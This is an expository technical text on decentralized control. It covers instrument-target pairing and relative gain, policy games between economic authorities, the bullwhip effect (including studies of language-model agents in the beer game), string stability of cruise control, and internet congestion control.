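Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances of two targets from their desired values, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two instruments:

e₁ = u₁ + 0.5u₂ + d₁,  e₂ = 0.5u₁ + u₂ + d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are constant outside influences. Each authority watches one error and keeps changing its instrument in proportion to it. If instrument 1 answers error 1 and instrument 2 answers error 2, then u₁' = −e₁ and u₂' = −e₂, which gives

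e₁' = −e₁ − 0.5e₂,  e₂' = −0.5e₁ − e₂.

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

(e₁ + e₂)' = −1.5(e₁ + e₂),  (e₁ − e₂)' = −0.5(e₁ − e₂).

The sum of the errors decays at rate 1.5 and their difference at rate 0.5, so both errors disappear.

Now swap the pairing, so that u₁' = −e₂ and u₂' = −e₁. If authority 2 leaves its instrument alone, e₂' = 0.5u₁' = −0.5e₂, and authority 1 removes the error it watches. Authority 2 does equally well if authority 1 leaves its instrument alone. But when both act,

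e₁' = −0.5e₁ − e₂,  e₂' = −e₁ − 0.5e₂,

and therefore

(e₁ + e₂)' = −1.5(e₁ + e₂),  (e₁ − e₂)' = +0.5(e₁ − e₂).

The difference now grows at rate 0.5. If the errors start at e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, then after four units of time they are about 0.07 and −0.07 with the first pairing, but 3.7 and −3.7 with the second.

Each authority's rule works alone, but the two rules fail together. Changing the pairing of instruments and targets fixes this without a new instrument or communication between the authorities.

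Suppose e₁ is too high and e₂ is too low. Authority 1 watches e₂ and raises u₁, which raises e₁ twice as much as e₂. Authority 2 watches e₁ and lowers u₂, which lowers e₂ twice as much as e₁. Each authority therefore adds more to the other's error than it removes from its own.

Adjusting more cautiously doesn't stop the divergence. If both authorities move at a tenth of the speed, the difference grows at a tenth of the rate, and it grows at any positive speeds they choose. The first pairing, however, is stable at any positive speeds.

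### A test for the pairing

Engineers who run chemical plants have to decide which valve should control which temperature, pressure or flow. In 1966 Edgar Bristol proposed a test for this, the *relative gain*. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, explain it as a ratio of two effects that a valve has on the quantity it would control. The ratio is the effect when all the other valves stay still divided by the effect when the other controllers hold their own quantities exactly constant.

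In the swapped pairing, raising u₁ by 1 raises e₂ by 0.5 if u₂ stays fixed. If authority 2 instead holds e₁ fixed, it must lower u₂ by 2, and e₂ changes by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The relative gain is the ratio of these effects, 0.5/(−1.5) = −1/3. It is negative because authority 2's response reverses the effect of instrument 1, so authority 1's rule now pushes e₂ the wrong way. In the original pairing, the two effects are 1 and 0.75, and the relative gain is 4/3.

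With two instruments and two targets, the relative gain for the pairing of 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 is

λ = 1/(1 − g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂)),

where gᵢⱼ is the effect of instrument j on target i. The other pairing has the relative gain 1 − λ. In the payments example the relative gain is 2 when the interest rate answers the balance of payments and −1 when the budget does, in agreement with Mundell's rule.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite recommend pairings with relative gains close to 1 and warn against negative ones. In one of their examples, a plant mixes a soft drink from water and sugar, with sugar making up a fifth of the weight. The relative gain for controlling the total amount is 0.8 with the water valve and 0.2 with the sugar valve, so the water valve should control the amount and the sugar valve the sweetness.

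In another example, each instrument affects its own target with strength 1. Instrument 1 also affects target 2 with strength 5, and instrument 2 affects target 1 with strength g. Each controller is stable alone. At g = 0.17 the relative gain is 6.7, and the two controllers together are stable but largely cancel each other's effects. At g = 0.2 both instruments affect the targets in the same proportion, so no controller can set the two targets independently. Above 0.2 the relative gain is negative and the pair diverges.

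A pairing with a negative relative gain can still work in some cases. In the swapped example, the authorities could use u₁' = −2e₂ and u₂' = +e₁. The errors then spiral in to zero at a rate of 0.25, so the growing difference was not a fixed mode. But authority 2 now adjusts in a direction that would be wrong if it acted alone, so if authority 1 stops, e₁ grows at a rate of 0.5. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe this danger in plants where engineers have tuned the loops one after another. The system works until one loop goes out of service or one valve reaches its limit.

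In *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants*, Hovd and Skogestad found that a pairing with a negative relative gain is sometimes the better choice for plants that are unstable without control. These plants need control anyway, so requiring that any loop can be switched off is much less useful.

With three or more authorities, positive relative gains don't guarantee that errors die out. For example, three authorities could form a ring in which each affects its own target with strength 1 and the next authority's target with strength 3. Any one of them can remove its own error, and any two can remove theirs together, but when all three act, the errors circulate and grow at rate 0.5. Each authority's relative gain is 1/28 on its own target, which is positive but far from 1, and 27/28 on the next authority's target. If each authority takes responsibility for the next one's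 target instead, the errors die out.

#### Authorities that choose their own speeds

Even with a good pairing, an authority might adjust too fast or too slowly for the others. A system is *D-stable* if the errors shrink to zero for every combination of positive adjustment speeds. *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control* (Casasanta and Simpson-Porco, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the economists Enthoven and Arrow.

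A small change in one coefficient can destroy D-stability. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco give an example in which two controllers are stable at all speeds if a certain coefficient is exactly zero. If it is 0.01 instead, the errors grow when the first controller is more than 200 times as fast as the second. They therefore require *robust* D-stability, which survives small changes in all the coefficients. The matched pairing in the two-authority example has this property.

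The algebra above assumes that targets respond to instruments at once. Real plants take time to respond, and a controller that keeps adjusting before its last change has taken effect can cause oscillations even with the right pairing. Casasanta and Simpson-Porco prove that if a stable linear plant's long-run responses are robustly D-stable, controllers that adjust slowly enough will keep it stable, even when operators switch any of them on or off or slow any of them down. Controllers can therefore be tuned separately without losing stability, although designing them separately can raise the cost considerably. The condition is difficult to check for large systems, and how to check it by computer is mostly an open problem.

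### Authorities that work out each other's rules

In Mundell's setting, each authority responds to one target and ignores the other authority. Masanao Aoki took up assignment problems in dynamic models in 1976. Kydland (1976), in *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, questioned Mundell's premise. He argued that both authorities care about all the targets but weigh them differently because they face different political pressures, and that each forms expectations about what the other will do.

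Kydland used a small model of the US economy in which the central bank sets the interest rate and the government sets its deficit. Both want output at 580 billion dollars and the balance of payments at zero, and both dislike abrupt changes in the instruments. In the first case, the central bank puts relatively more weight on the balance of payments and the government on output, as Mundell's rule would suggest. In the second, they swap weights. For each case Kydland computed an equilibrium, a pair of rules where neither authority could do better by changing only its own.

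If each authority followed a simple rule that responded to one target, assigning the targets to the wrong authorities would make the model diverge. In equilibrium, the model stayed stable when the authorities exchanged their weights, but it returned to its targets much more slowly. With random shocks, the exchange raised the variance of output from 1.26 to 2.82, while the balance of payments varied about as much as before.

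The authorities avoid divergence because they know the model and anticipate each other's rules. In the example with two errors, authorities with the same knowledge could calculate the final settings and move straight to them, even if each cared only about the target better suited to the other's instrument. Under Mundell's rule, once somebody has assigned each authority a target, the authority only has to watch that target and know which way its instrument moves it.

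Kydland also examined whether authorities that start out wrong about each other's rules would reach the equilibrium. Each authority in turn chose its best rule against the other's latest one. The rules converged quickly with the first set of weights and much more slowly after the exchange. If the government announced its decision first and the central bank then responded, both did slightly better, and the government's loss fell by about 3.5 per cent.

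### The cost of conflicting aims

Kydland's authorities want the same values for their targets, but Pindyck (1976), in *The Cost of Conflicting Objectives in Policy Formulation*, studied a sharper conflict, in which the fiscal authority cares only about prices and the monetary authority only about unemployment. Their different objectives make the problem a game, even though both authorities use the same model.

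The model had nine estimated equations for the US economy, covering consumption, several kinds of investment, interest rates, wages, prices and unemployment. The fiscal authority set government spending and the monetary authority set the money supply. Each incurred a penalty for moving its instrument away from a path of 4 per cent growth a year.

Each authority chose its complete plan for the twenty quarters from the start of 1957 and kept to it. Pindyck computed an equilibrium between these fixed plans, called an *open-loop Nash equilibrium*. He thought fixed plans were realistic for short-term policy, since governments seldom revise the overall direction of policy every quarter. Kydland preferred *feedback* equilibria, in which each authority responds to the current state of the economy and takes into account how the other will respond later.

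To measure how much the conflict raised the monetary authority's cost, Pindyck first held government spending close to its planned path with a very heavy penalty. He then lowered the penalty in steps until spending could move as freely as the money supply. The monetary authority's cost rose to 2.47 times its original value. Most of this increase came at the end. When the penalty was still ten times its final level, the cost had risen by only 18 per cent. In the reverse experiment, freeing the money supply raised the fiscal authority's cost by about 4 per cent.

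The monetary authority suffers more because its instrument works slowly. When the fiscal authority cuts spending to hold down prices, unemployment rises. The monetary authority expands the money supply faster, but this takes several quarters to affect output or jobs.

Pindyck warned that his experiment favoured the fiscal authority, because real governments cannot change taxes and spending as easily as a central bank can change the money supply. The fiscal authority did not have this advantage in the real conflict of 1974 and early 1975. The figures compare outcomes when the rival authority is free to act with outcomes when it is not. They do not measure the loss relative to a single planner, because authorities with opposed aims have no shared objective for a planner to optimize.

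A 1977 companion study by Pindyck used both open-loop plans and rules that responded to the state of the economy. Conflict between the authorities did serious damage in the first four to six quarters. They then settled into an implicit compromise in which each missed its targets by only a little, though by more than if they had cooperated. This did little to reassure Pindyck, because governments often plan for short periods and change their objectives from year to year. He also found that a single authority controlled some targets. House building, for instance, could not increase rapidly unless that served the monetary authority's aims.

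According to Blinder (1982), economists widely agreed that the authorities should coordinate or merge. Even Milton Friedman, who distrusted government, wanted the Federal Reserve under the administration's control. Blinder himself raised the possibility that more coordination could make things worse if the coordinated policy relied on a bad forecast. Two separate authorities with different forecasts may partly offset each other's mistakes, whereas a merged one would apply both instruments in the same wrong direction.

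### When people anticipate policy

All these calculations treat the economy as a plant that responds to an instrument in the same way whatever rule the authorities follow. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected that people form expectations about policy, so the responses economists measured under one policy may change under another.

Suppose output rises by 1 when money growth is a percentage point higher than people expected, and does not respond to growth they expected. As long as money growth varies at random, an economist will measure an effect of 1. The central bank then starts raising money growth after every year of low output. People can see that output was low, so they expect the increase, and the effect falls to zero.

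Anticipation could turn a good pairing into a bad one. Suppose that in the matched pairing from earlier, once people foresee the authorities' adjustments, each instrument's effect on its own target falls from 1 to 0.4, while its effect on the other target stays at 0.5. The difference between the errors then grows, following (e₁ − e₂)' = +0.1(e₁ − e₂). The relative gain is now about −1.8, but an economist who calculated it from the old data would get 4/3 and expect no trouble.

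In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott went further and argued that optimal control is the wrong tool for economic planning when people look ahead. One of their examples was a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build there anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People know this, so they build. A government that always chooses the best action from the present onwards ends up worse off than one bound by its announcement.

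The same difficulty can arise between two authorities. Kydland noted that when the government plans first, to influence the central bank, its original plan is generally no longer the best one after the first period. The central bank will foresee that the government will change its plan. His equilibrium rules allow for this, and for each authority changing its rule when the other does. But he assumed that everyone else in the economy would keep the same rules, and acknowledged that rational people would not.

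The algebra of pairing still holds however people respond under the rules in force. But past data do not show how people will respond to new rules, so a designer has to model how they form expectations or measure their responses again after the change. In *Policy Decentralization and Exchange Rate Management in Interdependent Economies*, Buiter and Eaton modeled two countries with independent authorities and people with rational expectations. They found that neither a fixed nor a freely floating exchange rate is likely to be best. A central bank that wants to stabilize output may have to reinforce a movement in the exchange rate instead of resisting it.

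## Supply chains and lines of cars: local reactions that amplify

With the wrong pairing, two policy authorities drive each other's errors up without limit. In a long chain of controllers, a small disturbance at one end can grow much larger by the time it reaches the other, even if each controller reacts sensibly to its neighbour and every disturbance eventually dies out.

### The bullwhip effect

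Executives at Procter & Gamble named the *bullwhip effect*. Babies used the company's Pampers at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and the wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much delivery delays and forecasting contribute to this amplification in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*.

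In their model, a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods. Deliveries take L periods, so the retailer orders enough each time to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L times the forecast. Its order replaces what it has just sold and adds any change in the target:

order = D + (L/p)(D − D′),

where D is the latest demand and D′ is the demand p periods earlier, which has just dropped out of the average. If demand varies independently from one period to the next, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is at least

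1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With a delay of two periods and a forecast over five, the ratio is 2.12. The formula is exact for the rule above, but the ratio can be higher if the retailer also keeps a safety stock and recalculates it from recent forecast errors.

Firms further up the chain apply the same rule to the orders they receive. Suppose demand has long been 100 and then rises permanently to 110. The retailer's forecast rises by 2 in each of the next five periods, so its target rises by 4 each time and it orders 114. The wholesaler sees a rise of 14 and orders about 120. The distributor orders 127, and the factory starts making 138. Once the retailer's forecast has caught up, the factory cuts production to about 95, less than it made before demand rose.

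Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a companion chapter, compare chains with and without shared data on customer demand. For four stages with L = 2 and p = 5, their formulas give these ratios of order variance to demand variance:

| Stage | Each firm sees only the orders it receives (lower bound) | All firms see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
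| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Without shared data, the ratios multiply from stage to stage. The factory's true figure is higher than the bound because successive orders are no longer independent. Tracing the orders through all four stages of this example gives a figure of about 38.

With shared data, all four firms use the same forecast, and the delays add up instead. The factory's ratio equals that of a single firm with a delay of eight periods. Sharing removes more than half of the variance but does not end the amplification. Every firm still has to cover its own delivery delay, so each revision of the forecast moves all four targets in the same direction.

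A firm that never changed its target would pass on exactly the orders it received, so there would be no bullwhip effect, but it would also fail to adapt to a lasting change in demand. Averaging demand over more periods is a compromise. With p = 20, the ratio falls to 1.22 per stage and the lower bound for four stages to about 2.2, but a forecast then takes twenty periods to adjust fully.

Forecasts and delays are only two of the causes that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang identified in 1997. Firms also order in large batches, and customers stock up during price promotions. Buyers who expect a shortage may inflate their orders because they think the supplier will ration goods by order size. Sharing data on customer demand would not remove that incentive.

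### Language-model agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the *beer game*, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order. The players cannot communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and a shipment takes two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs $1. In the standard version, customers want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 after that. The players all want the lowest total cost, so the game is a team problem.

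People play the beer game badly. Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that the bullwhip effect appears even without the usual operational causes, partly because players give too little weight to beer they have ordered but not yet received. Letting players see one another's inventories weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats this comparison with language models in place of eleven groups of managers. *AIM-Bench* (2025) uses the game to look for biases in language models that manage inventory, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses it to compare agents that only react with agents that try to anticipate the rest of the chain.

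In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models run all four stages and compared the models' costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In some runs, the researchers gave every agent the current customer demand or limited its spending.

| Who plays (20 weeks) | Average cost | With demand shared | With demand shared and a budget |
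|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 11,743 | | |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 7,093 | 4,383 | |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model (Alibaba) | 728 | 678 | 652 |

Long and colleagues call the last model Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B in the table of these costs. The model's best result is 80 per cent below the students' average.

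The eleven student teams behind that average had costs ranging from about 700 to 8,800, and Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team, with a cost of about 209,000, as an anomaly. Seven of the eleven had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average without shared data. The Qwen model's lead is more convincing because its average with shared data was lower than the best student team's cost.

As in the theory, shared demand data reduced costs without eliminating the bullwhip effect. GPT-4o mini's cost fell to 2,171 when it received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much demand varied, but the newer models did worse with that information than with current demand alone. Information about inventories or goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. An optimal controller could ignore any data it did not need, so these agents were evidently far from optimal.

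#### Variation between runs

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week version thirty times with identical demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, with a standard deviation of 45 per cent of the average and a worst run of 8,644. The Qwen model's cost averaged 1,585, with a standard deviation of 26 per cent of the average and a worst run of 2,847.

The Qwen retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew from stage to stage and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when customers wanted exactly 4 cases every week, so the only source of variation was the agents' own randomness. In a linear model of the chain, random variation in one firm's decisions grows at each further stage in the same way as variation in demand.

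Asking the Qwen model for the same decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for ordering and, for example, overreact to unfilled orders.

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to low costs, worked much better. A single Qwen model learned from the experience of all four stages, and a copy of it then ran each stage using only local information. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

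The comparison does not quite establish their conclusion that agents trained on local objectives do not learn to coordinate. In the version of shared training used for their main results, each agent's reward also depended on its own later costs. The clearest difference is that one model learned from all four positions in the chain, which may have mattered more than any shared objective.

Capping each agent's spending at twice total customer demand also lowered the untrained Qwen model's average cost by about 22 per cent and its worst cost by 45 per cent. Setting such a cap requires a fairly good estimate of customer demand, which firms far up a real supply chain may not have.

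### Keeping a constant distance

Cars in a single lane also form a chain in which each driver reacts to the car ahead. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car. A line can be stable in the ordinary sense, meaning that it settles down after every disturbance, without being string stable. In such a line, the tenth car may have to brake much harder than the second.

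Suppose each car has a radar and a controller designed to keep it exactly 10 metres behind the car ahead. The leader slows from 25 to 20 metres per second and stays at that speed. The second car reacts slightly late, so the gap shrinks to 8 metres. To restore the gap, the second car must drive slower than 20 metres per second for a while. The third car therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the second did, and must slow down even more.

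Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that no linear rule of this kind avoids the problem. They assume identical cars that all use the same rule, control their acceleration and measure only the gap ahead. Let |T(ω)| be the factor by which a spacing error that oscillates at frequency ω grows from one car to the next. If each car's feedback loop is stable, then

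∫ ln|T(ω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0,

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where errors shrink and positive where they grow. Errors always shrink at very high frequencies, because a heavy car cannot follow rapid oscillations. The integral can then be zero or more only if errors grow at some lower frequency. A different linear rule can change which oscillations grow and by how much, but some always will.

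In one of their examples, errors that repeat about every seven seconds grow by 21 per cent per car. They are 6.7 times as large after ten cars and 45 times as large after twenty, though real cars would reach their braking limits or collide before then. The supply chain with L = 2 and p = 5 amplifies some patterns even more. When demand rises and falls in a ten-period cycle, the swings in orders grow by 80 per cent at each stage.

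One solution is to let the gap depend on speed. If the target gap is the distance a car covers in one second, it shrinks by 5 metres when the speed falls from 25 to 20 metres per second. A follower that has come 5 metres closer while braking is then at the right distance and doesn't need to slow down further. Another solution is to broadcast the leader's position to every car. In Seiler and colleagues' example, giving this information the same weight as the gap ahead lowers the largest growth factor from 1.21 to 0.605, so all errors shrink.

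Watching the car behind as well as the one ahead doesn't solve the problem if each car responds equally to both gaps. The cars then behave as if springs joined them. When a steady headwind pushes on every car, the first spring has to pull the whole line, so the error in the first gap grows in proportion to the number of cars. (This assumes that the controllers do not accumulate past errors and correct for them.)

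### Cruise control on the road

*Adaptive cruise control* keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car ahead. Commercial systems let the gap grow with speed, so Seiler and colleagues' theorem does not rule out string stability for them. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles and found that none was string stable (*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, 2019).

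The manufacturers do not publish their control rules, so Gunter and colleagues estimated them from the cars' behaviour. Their model is

acceleration = k₁(s − s₀ − tv) + k₂(v′ − v),

where s is the gap, s₀ the gap at a standstill, t the time gap that the driver selects, v the car's speed and v′ the speed of the car ahead. They also allow for a sensor delay of up to a second. Every car was string unstable at both its closest and its widest setting.

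Without the delay, this rule is string stable only if

k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2,

and delay makes stability harder to achieve. For the values that Gunter and colleagues estimated, the left side is always below 0.9. The cars respond too weakly for the distance they keep. One model, at its widest setting of about two seconds, would need to respond almost three times as strongly to differences in speed.

They confirmed the result with seven cars of the same model following a leader at the closest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, and each car braked harder than the one ahead of it. The drop of 6 miles per hour grew to 25 by the last car, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The last car fell below its system's minimum speed of 25 miles per hour, and the system returned control to the driver. The estimated model had predicted a drop of only 21 miles per hour.

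In simulations, the widest setting made disturbances grow much more slowly for most of the cars. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of road tests, also reports unstable behaviour at short time gaps, while longer gaps favoured string stability. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) simulated lines of moderate length using a model of a 2015 electric car, and found that a string-unstable system may even reduce some disturbances. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the seven systems with human drivers, and note that the systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

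### One car that stops a wave

Human drivers can produce traffic waves without any obstacle. In ring-road experiments described in *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), drivers soon began to speed up and brake in turn, and after about 90 seconds a steady wave was travelling through the line. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* that one automated car among 22 could remove such a wave. Fuel economy improved, and drivers braked hard less often. The wave came back when a person took over the automated car again.

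A rough calculation shows why one automated car can be enough. Each car on a ring multiplies a disturbance by some factor, and the disturbance dies out if the product of these factors is less than 1. If each of 21 human drivers enlarges it by 5 per cent, together they multiply it by 2.8, so the automated car must pass on less than 36 per cent of what reaches it. It can do this by leaving a larger gap and changing speed gently. With 42 human drivers, it would have to pass on less than 13 per cent.

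On an open road, a disturbance may grow again among the drivers behind the automated car, but it does not come back to that car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes the measured effect of a single automated car in one of four lanes, during a trial with 100 such cars on the I-24 motorway near Nashville. In dense traffic, the car reduced both the oscillations in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. The other drivers did not need to know the automated car's rule, unlike the second controller in Witsenhausen's problem, who must know the first controller's rule.

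### Large networks and their dimension

Rules that damp disturbances between neighbours may still fail to hold a large group together. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh et al., 2011) studies agents on regular grids, all subject to random disturbances, that correct their positions using only local information. Whether a large formation stays *coherent*, meaning that it moves almost like a solid object, depends on the grid's dimension. A long single line cannot stay coherent with local feedback alone, while a three-dimensional grid can under certain conditions.

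The simplest version has agents that move towards each of their neighbours at a rate equal to the distance between them, while independent random pushes of unit strength act on every agent. (Here "position" means the deviation from an agent's assigned place.) To avoid special cases at the edges, let the grids wrap around, so that a line becomes a ring. An agent's average squared distance from the group's average is then:

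| Agents | Ring | Square grid | Cubic grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 171 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | about 41,700 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The figure grows in proportion to the number of agents on a ring, grows only with the logarithm of that number on a square grid, and approaches a limit on a cubic grid. In higher dimensions, each agent has more neighbours, and corrections can travel between distant parts of the group along many more paths.

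The agents on the ring cannot detect the problem locally, because the average squared error in the gap between two neighbours stays at about one half however long the ring is. Over long distances the errors add up, so whole stretches of the formation slowly spread out and bunch up again, which Bamieh compares to the motion of an accordion.

Cars are harder to keep together because their controllers set acceleration instead of speed. If each car measures only its position and speed relative to its neighbours, the squared deviation on a ring grows with the cube of the number of cars. If each car also uses its own speedometer to hold a common speed, the squared deviation grows only in proportion to the number of cars, as in the table.

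A common reference removes the limit. If each agent on the ring also measures its own deviation from its assigned place, and corrects it with one hundredth of the strength it uses for each neighbour, its average squared deviation stays at about 2.5, even with a million agents. Broadcasting the leader's position does the same for a line of cars. Each controller still acts on its own, but all of them receive one piece of information that does not have to pass along the chain.

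## Internet congestion control: local decisions that add up

Internet traffic also depends on a shared signal. Each computer decides for itself how fast to send data, and it needs to know nothing about the other computers except how congested its route is.

### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes how Jacobson and Mike Karels traced such collapses to the rules senders followed, and how they fixed those rules.

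A computer sends data in packets, which the receiver acknowledges. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. The standard specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time. Jacobson calculated that this is long enough only at loads of up to 30 per cent. On a busier network, many packets that seemed lost were still waiting in a queue. The extra copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more packets and led to more copies.

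Better timers removed most of the unnecessary copies, but senders also had to respond to real congestion. Queues in a congested network grow exponentially, so Jacobson argued that the network will stabilize only if senders cut back at least as fast as the queues grow. His rule adjusts the *window*, the number of packets a sender may have in transit at once. A sender halves its window when it detects a loss and otherwise adds one packet per round trip.

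Jacobson compared the old and new rules on four simultaneous transfers over one link. With the old rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted, and one transfer got almost nothing. With the new rules, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the link's full capacity.

The rule also tends to even out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders have windows of 8 and 2 packets, and both detect a loss whenever their windows add up to more than 10. Halving both windows cuts the gap from 6 to 3, and adding one packet to each leaves it unchanged. After the next two losses the gap is 1.5 and then 0.75. Neither sender needs any information about the other. If both increased their windows by the same percentage instead, one window would stay four times as large as the other.

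### A price for each link

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that rules of this type can solve an optimization problem for a whole network. Suppose that each user's benefit is a function of their data rate, and that the aim is to maximize the sum of all benefits without exceeding any link's capacity. A planner would need to know every benefit function and every link. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, divide the work between the users and the links instead:

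- Each link raises its price when the total traffic on it exceeds its capacity, and lowers the price when there is capacity to spare.
- Each user adds up the prices along their route and chooses the rate x that maximizes their own benefit minus price × x.

Suppose two users share a link of capacity 10, and their benefits from sending at rate x are log x and 3 log x (natural logarithms). At price p, the first user's best rate is 1/p and the second's is 3/p. Together they use 4/p, which equals the link's capacity when p is 0.4. The rates are then 2.5 and 7.5.

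No other division gives a higher total benefit. At these rates, a small increase is worth 0.4 per unit to either user, so moving capacity from one to the other would not raise the total. The total is 6.96, compared with 6.44 if each user gets 5. The link needs no information about the users' benefits, and neither user needs to know the capacity or the other's benefit.

The total price a user faces also depends on the length of its route. Suppose there are two links, each with capacity 10 and one local user, and a third user's route crosses both. Each user's benefit from sending at rate x is log x. The price on each link settles at 0.15. The local users get 6.67 each and the third gets 3.33, because every unit the third user sends takes capacity from both of the others.

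Nobody has to pay these prices. A link can convey its price through lost packets, or by setting a single bit in some of the packets it carries, and the sender's software treats that signal as a cost. In one of the rules that Kelly and colleagues studied, a user's rate follows

x' = k(w − px),

where w is the user's weight (1 or 3 in the example) and k sets the speed of adjustment. The rate rises steadily and falls in proportion to its own size, much like Jacobson's window, and it comes to rest at w/p.

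Kelly and colleagues proved that their rules are stable by finding a single quantity for the whole network that keeps increasing until the rates reach the optimum. Users who each respond only to their own costs therefore increase this shared quantity together. It has only one peak, whereas the objective in Witsenhausen's problem can have several local optima. The theory doesn't require information to travel as fast as the effects of users' decisions, because it concerns where the rates settle, not the best response to every disturbance along the way.

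Unlike the members of a team, the users in this theory have different aims. They can still maximize their total benefit if the price reflects everything that matters about the shared limit, every user's benefit is concave (each extra unit is worth less than the one before), everyone responds to the price as the theory assumes, and nobody adjusts too abruptly.

### Benefits that come all at once

Without concave benefits, there may be no price that balances the link. Suppose two people want to make video calls. Each call needs a rate of 6, and is worth 1 at that rate and nothing below it. The best use of a link with capacity 10 is to let one person call. But at any price below 1/6 both ask for 6, and at any price above 1/6 neither asks for anything. At exactly 1/6 both are indifferent between calling and not calling, so the price doesn't determine who should call. Like the two devices that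 share a radio channel, they need some other way to take turns.

### Reacting too strongly or too late

In the example with two users, suppose the link updates its price in steps, changing it by g times the excess traffic. If g is 0.01 and the price starts at 0.2, it moves to 0.3, 0.333 and 0.353 and approaches 0.4. If g is 0.1, the price moves further from 0.4 at each step even when it starts at 0.41, going to 0.386, 0.423 and then 0.369. Low and Lapsley prove that the rates converge if the step size g is small enough. Their bound on the step size is smaller when routes cross more links or more users share the busiest link.

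Delay limits the speed of adjustment further. In the simplest case, a controller corrects an error e at a rate proportional to its value T seconds earlier:

e'(t) = −k e(t − T).

The error dies out only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. When kT equals π/2, the error cos(kt) satisfies the equation, so it oscillates forever. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

If the link instead changes its price continuously, a small rise in price near 0.4 cuts the total rate by 25 times as much, so k is 25g. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, g must be less than about 0.63. If a thousand such pairs of users share a link of capacity 10,000, their combined response is a thousand times as strong, so the limit on g is a thousand times smaller.

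Low and Lapsley also claimed that the rates still converge when users and links update at different times and use old information, provided the step is small enough and the intervals between updates are bounded. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article*, found an error that left one of their proofs incomplete and proposed a repair. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, reported that earlier researchers had found fairness and stability hard to reconcile in a related class of rules that use delay as the signal. He described a family of rules that is fair and has better stability properties.

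### Senders that take more than their share

So far, each user has ignored their own effect on the price. In another version, users offer payments and the link divides its capacity in proportion to them. The two users in the example would offer 1 and 3 if they still ignored their effect on the price, but only 0.63 and 1.10 if they took it into account. The price then falls from 0.4 to 0.17, the rates become 3.66 and 6.34, and the total benefit drops slightly, from 6.96 to 6.84. This problem shrinks as the number of users grows, because each has less influence on the price.

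A sender that ignores the signal is harder to deal with, since it takes whatever capacity the others give up. Jacobson acknowledged that rules at the endpoints can keep traffic within capacity but cannot guarantee fair shares. Only the routers where flows meet have enough information for that, and he considered control at the routers the next big step.

A sender can follow the congestion control rule on every connection and still get a larger share of a link by opening several connections. If each connection gets an equal part of the link, a service with five connections gets five sixths of it and a competitor with one gets one sixth, a third of what it would get if the two services shared the link equally.

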